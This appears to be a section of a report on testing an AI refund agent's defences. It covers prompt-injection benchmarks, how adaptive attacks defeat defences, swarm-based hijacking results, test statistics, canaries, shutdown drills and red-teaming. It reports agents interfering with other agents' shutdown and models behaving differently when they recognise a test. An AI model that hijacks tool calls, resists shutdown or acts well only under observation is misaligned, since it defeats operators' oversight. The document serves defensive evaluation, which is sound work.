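| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants money sent to another account. The benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated bank to see whether the bill was paid and where money went. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might hijack that model too.

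The benchmark produces two main measures:

- Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

Attack success rate and benign utility are both necessary measures, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but also a benign utility of 0%. A third measure, utility under attack, counts the attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

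A low attack success rate can mislead. On 629 cases, 1% means about six successful attacks. If the same six succeed every time, an attacker who finds one of them has a reliable way in. A good score may also be due to the model rather than the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence would have appeared to work well.

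The set has apparently grown, since *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations. Scores from different years are therefore not always comparable.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack uses text written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker sees whether each attempt worked, adjusts the next one, and may also know how the defence operates. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a defence against any particular attack is easy to build, and they intended AgentDojo to be a framework to which adaptive attacks could be added. But many developers reported results only against the fixed attacks.

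Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. The original evaluations of most defences had found attack success near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ma and colleagues later tested ten defences with an attacker that needed fewer resources and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. A small study by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, focused on Progent.

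| Type of defence | Example | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Filter that screens incoming text | PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| Filter that removes suspicious text | DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
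| Action rules plus a model's judgement | DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Rules on tool calls | Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

The rows come from different models and attackers, so the pattern is more informative than any single comparison. Defences that try to recognise hostile text become much less effective when the text changes. Rules on actions are less affected, because rewording an email doesn't change which tool calls they permit. Narisetty and colleagues say only that their result is consistent with this explanation, since they used one small model and one handwritten style of attack.

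An attack-test score depends heavily on the tester, as results for the PIGuard filter show. Fixed attacks against it succeeded 0% of the time, while the attacker used by Ma and colleagues succeeded 28% of the time. The rate reached 71% in tests by Nasr and colleagues, which used a different model and an attacker who could also see the filter's confidence score.

The defences also reduced benign utility. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut it by a quarter to a half on every model Ma and colleagues tried. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, which tracks where values come from, reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Ma and colleagues built ROPE themselves.

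Attack success can also depend on how much of the task the user specifies. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. Attacks against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of task. The refund agent falls between these two cases, because its instructions come from the shop and the details come from customers' emails.

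Another 2026 test, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups meant to keep a secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that such a filter can protect a known secret, but the shop can't write one to catch undeserved refunds.

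### Stronger attackers, different answers

By autumn 2026 the best models resisted old prompt injection attacks well. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted one harmless but unrelated tool call, and had teams of AI agents search for text that would cause it. The strongest attacking model was Gemini 4 Argon.

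| Model under attack | Hijacked within 150 tries | Hijacked within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against a finished product. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' outside defences and used attacks with harmless goals, which a model is less likely to refuse. They chose such goals to test a model's ability to ignore planted instructions separately from its ability to recognise dangerous requests. The results don't show that a policy kernel would fail, because the kernel would still have to permit the model's call.

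The result of an attack test depends partly on how capable the attacker is. Three weaker Gemini models, given 150 tries per scenario, failed to hijack Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking itself under the same limit, succeeded in 13. A system that resists this year's attackers may therefore fail against next year's, even if nobody changes its defences.

### The arithmetic of zero successes

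Suppose testers attack the refund agent 200 times and never succeed. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 200 failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%. For other numbers of clean attempts n, the limit is roughly 3/n.

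| Clean attempts | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 879, as in Uchibeke's test | 0.34% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

If each hostile email had a 1.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed is about 78%. To lower that estimate to 5%, the shop would need about 5,800 test attempts with no successful attack.

Small tests that find successes are just as uncertain. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) raised attack success against one detector from zero to 31% on AgentDojo, but used only 16 cases. Five successes in 16 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 59%.

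The formula also treats the attempts as a random sample of what real attackers will do. If 200 emails are variations on ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten attempts, for which the limit is 26%. An adaptive attacker also drops the ideas that fail and develops those that come close. The weaker Gemini models failed in all 100 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 3% for attackers like them, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 13%.

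Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Presumably some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and repetition helps less on those. Operators should therefore ask for the success rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

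### Measuring a detector

Detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate, because any detector can catch more attacks by raising more alarms. The shop could run both candidates on 10,000 ordinary emails, about four months of work at 80 a day, and set each threshold so that ten emails cause an alarm. At that threshold, it would measure each detector's recall, the share of harmful runs caught. The final comparison should use new ordinary emails, since a threshold fitted to one set usually does worse on another. Even then, ten alarms in 10,000 could come from a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

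As with stopping time, an average time to detection can hide the worst cases. Runs that the detector never flags have no detection time, so the shop should list them separately. For the skipped look-ups, the natural measure is the number of unchecked refunds that go out before detection.

#### Canaries

A canary is a planted file, account or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on such decoys in September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys* describes them as a source of reliable alerts that can reduce alert fatigue. The shop could add an invented customer to its database and have the mail server search outgoing messages for that customer's address. If a hijacked agent emailed the full customer table in readable form, the search would find the address.

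Canaries largely avoid the base-rate problem because ordinary work shouldn't touch them, although a search through every record might. The shop can also test its alarm at any time by having someone use a canary and timing the alert. But canaries can't detect case B, because an agent that refunds genuine orders too readily never deals with an invented customer.

Attackers may learn to avoid decoys. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre as expecting AI attack tools to trip decoys because the tools currently favour speed over stealth. That advantage could disappear if the tools became slower and stealthier.

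#### Replaying incidents

An operator can also replay a past incident against its new controls, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend doing this before restarting agents, according to the National Law Review. A replay can confirm that the repair works, but it is weak evidence of how the controls would handle a new incident.

Another weakness of a recording is that the agent carries on with the same steps even after a control refuses one, while a live agent might look for a way round. The shop should replay the recording to test the alarm, and use the live rerun in its restart procedure to see what happens after a refusal.

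### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill as a check that an agent told to stop has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. The article says the drill must be run with agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports supporting evidence from tests of 17 models, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

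Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes giving a test agent several harmless changes to make, including a queued update and a pending message, and withdrawing its permission halfway through. For the shop, a drill in a copy of its systems might go as follows:

1. Start all five refund agents. Have one create a sub-agent, one schedule a job for ten minutes later, and one queue a refund.
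2. Confirm that every credential works and every connection is open. Otherwise, something that was already broken will look as if the drill had stopped it.
3. Without warning the staff on duty, trigger an alarm that should lead to a stop. Record when they order it.
4. Check each part using records the agents can't alter.
5. Record the time of the last effect anywhere in the system, and subtract the time of the order.

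| What should be dead | Independent check | How a failure could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Try each one from another machine at once | After an hour, an expired token looks like a revoked one |
| Connections | Read the network equipment's traffic log | The agent's own screen says "stopped" |
| Sub-agents | Look for requests at the model gateway | The sub-agent uses a different identifier |
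| Queued refunds | Read the payment service's records | The refund goes out when the queue restarts |
| Scheduled jobs | Wait until after the scheduled time | Staff end the drill too early |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and their models, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. The shop should also check that its quarantine preserved the logs and the machine's memory, because a drill that stops everything but loses this evidence is only a partial success.

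A drill that leaves the shutdown decision to the staff on duty tests whether anyone knows they are allowed to make it. Oren Perez's analysis of 1,213 AI incidents, reported by Financial Express, found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal, not technical.

A drill with a cooperative agent tests only the shutdown machinery. The shop should repeat the drill with a copy of the agent that has no connection to real systems and is instructed to keep working by any route it can find. Even after 20 successful drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so the drills are better evidence of which parts work than of how reliable the whole shutdown process is. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, also recommends practising essential work without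 the AI. The shop's staff could spend a morning issuing refunds by hand.

### Red-teaming by people and by models

In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker. IT Brew reports that Scale AI, which tests agents for businesses, starts by listing about 15 categories of harm with examples of safe, bad and borderline output. It then runs automated tests, followed by human testing. In one recent project for a professional-services firm, the human testers got the agents to break their rules 68% of the time.

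People used to be clearly better than automated searches at finding attacks that work. In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people collectively succeeded on every one of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from a public competition between human testers worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A library of past human attacks is therefore now a weak test, though the result doesn't show that people have fallen behind, because nobody had adapted those old attacks to the newer models.

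A red team can test staff as well as software. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes how CISA's own team attacked two organisations at their request. At one, the team took over several workstations and moved to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the other, staff caught and isolated the first attempt.

Using AI models as the red team is cheaper, but the breach of Hugging Face began in a test of models' hacking ability. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before deployment. According to The Vanguard USA, they want AI systems used as attackers only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. For the shop, that means invented customers, a fake payment service and no route to the internet, all confirmed by a person before the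 attacking model starts. The agencies also advise operators to use independent evaluators and to start or resume work only when senior leaders accept the risk. The National Law Review says operators should attack their monitors too, and treat any text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as OpenAI and Apollo Research found in their work on covert actions. A clean result could then mean that the agent behaves well only during tests. To avoid this problem when testing its policy kernel and stop mechanism, the shop can replace the model with a script that makes the harmful calls. The script can't recognise a test, and the kernel should refuse harmful calls whatever their origin. A script can't be used to test a detector that assesses an agent's normal behaviour or reasoning, because that requires a real model doing realistic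 work.

### Proofs against live testing

The arithmetic above gives advocates of proofs a good argument and supports Anderson's view that attack tests are a poor way to prove security. No number of failed attacks can show that the success rate is zero, while a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point to SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input became part of a database command. Programmers solved it by fixing the structure of the command before adding the input, not by getting better at recognising hostile input.

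Supporters of live testing reply that proofs cover only a description of the system, which may differ from the system attackers face. Tether's proofs did not cover the hard links that its tracer missed, and Anthropic's supposedly closed test environments had an open internet connection. Labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that most systems trust whatever the user types, so a stranger's text gains the user's authority when the user pastes it in.

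Hempel and colleagues' work on Kairos suggests a sensible division between what to guarantee and what to test. They guarantee that no outside effect escapes the monitor, whatever the agent does, provided that the monitored channels are the only ones, the model's provider isn't working with the attacker, and the host and monitor work correctly. They don't guarantee that the monitor will release the right actions, because that depends on what the user wanted, so they measure this with attacks.

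Proofs are therefore better evidence about what an agent can reach, and tests about whether a control judges an action correctly. Tests are also the way to check a proof's assumptions. The shop's argument that it can lose at most $10,000 an hour in refunds is a small proof of this kind. The $1 refund sent straight to the payment service tests one of its assumptions, that every refund passes through the gateway. Someone can test the other three as well:

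| Assumption behind the limit | Test in a copy of the systems |
|---|---|
| The breaker counts a refund before paying it | Request fifty refunds at the same moment |
| All five agents share one count | Have each agent request ten refunds |
| The breaker stays open until a person closes it | Wait an hour and request another |

The shop should repeat these tests whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, because any of these changes can break an assumption behind the $10,000 calculation without altering the figures.
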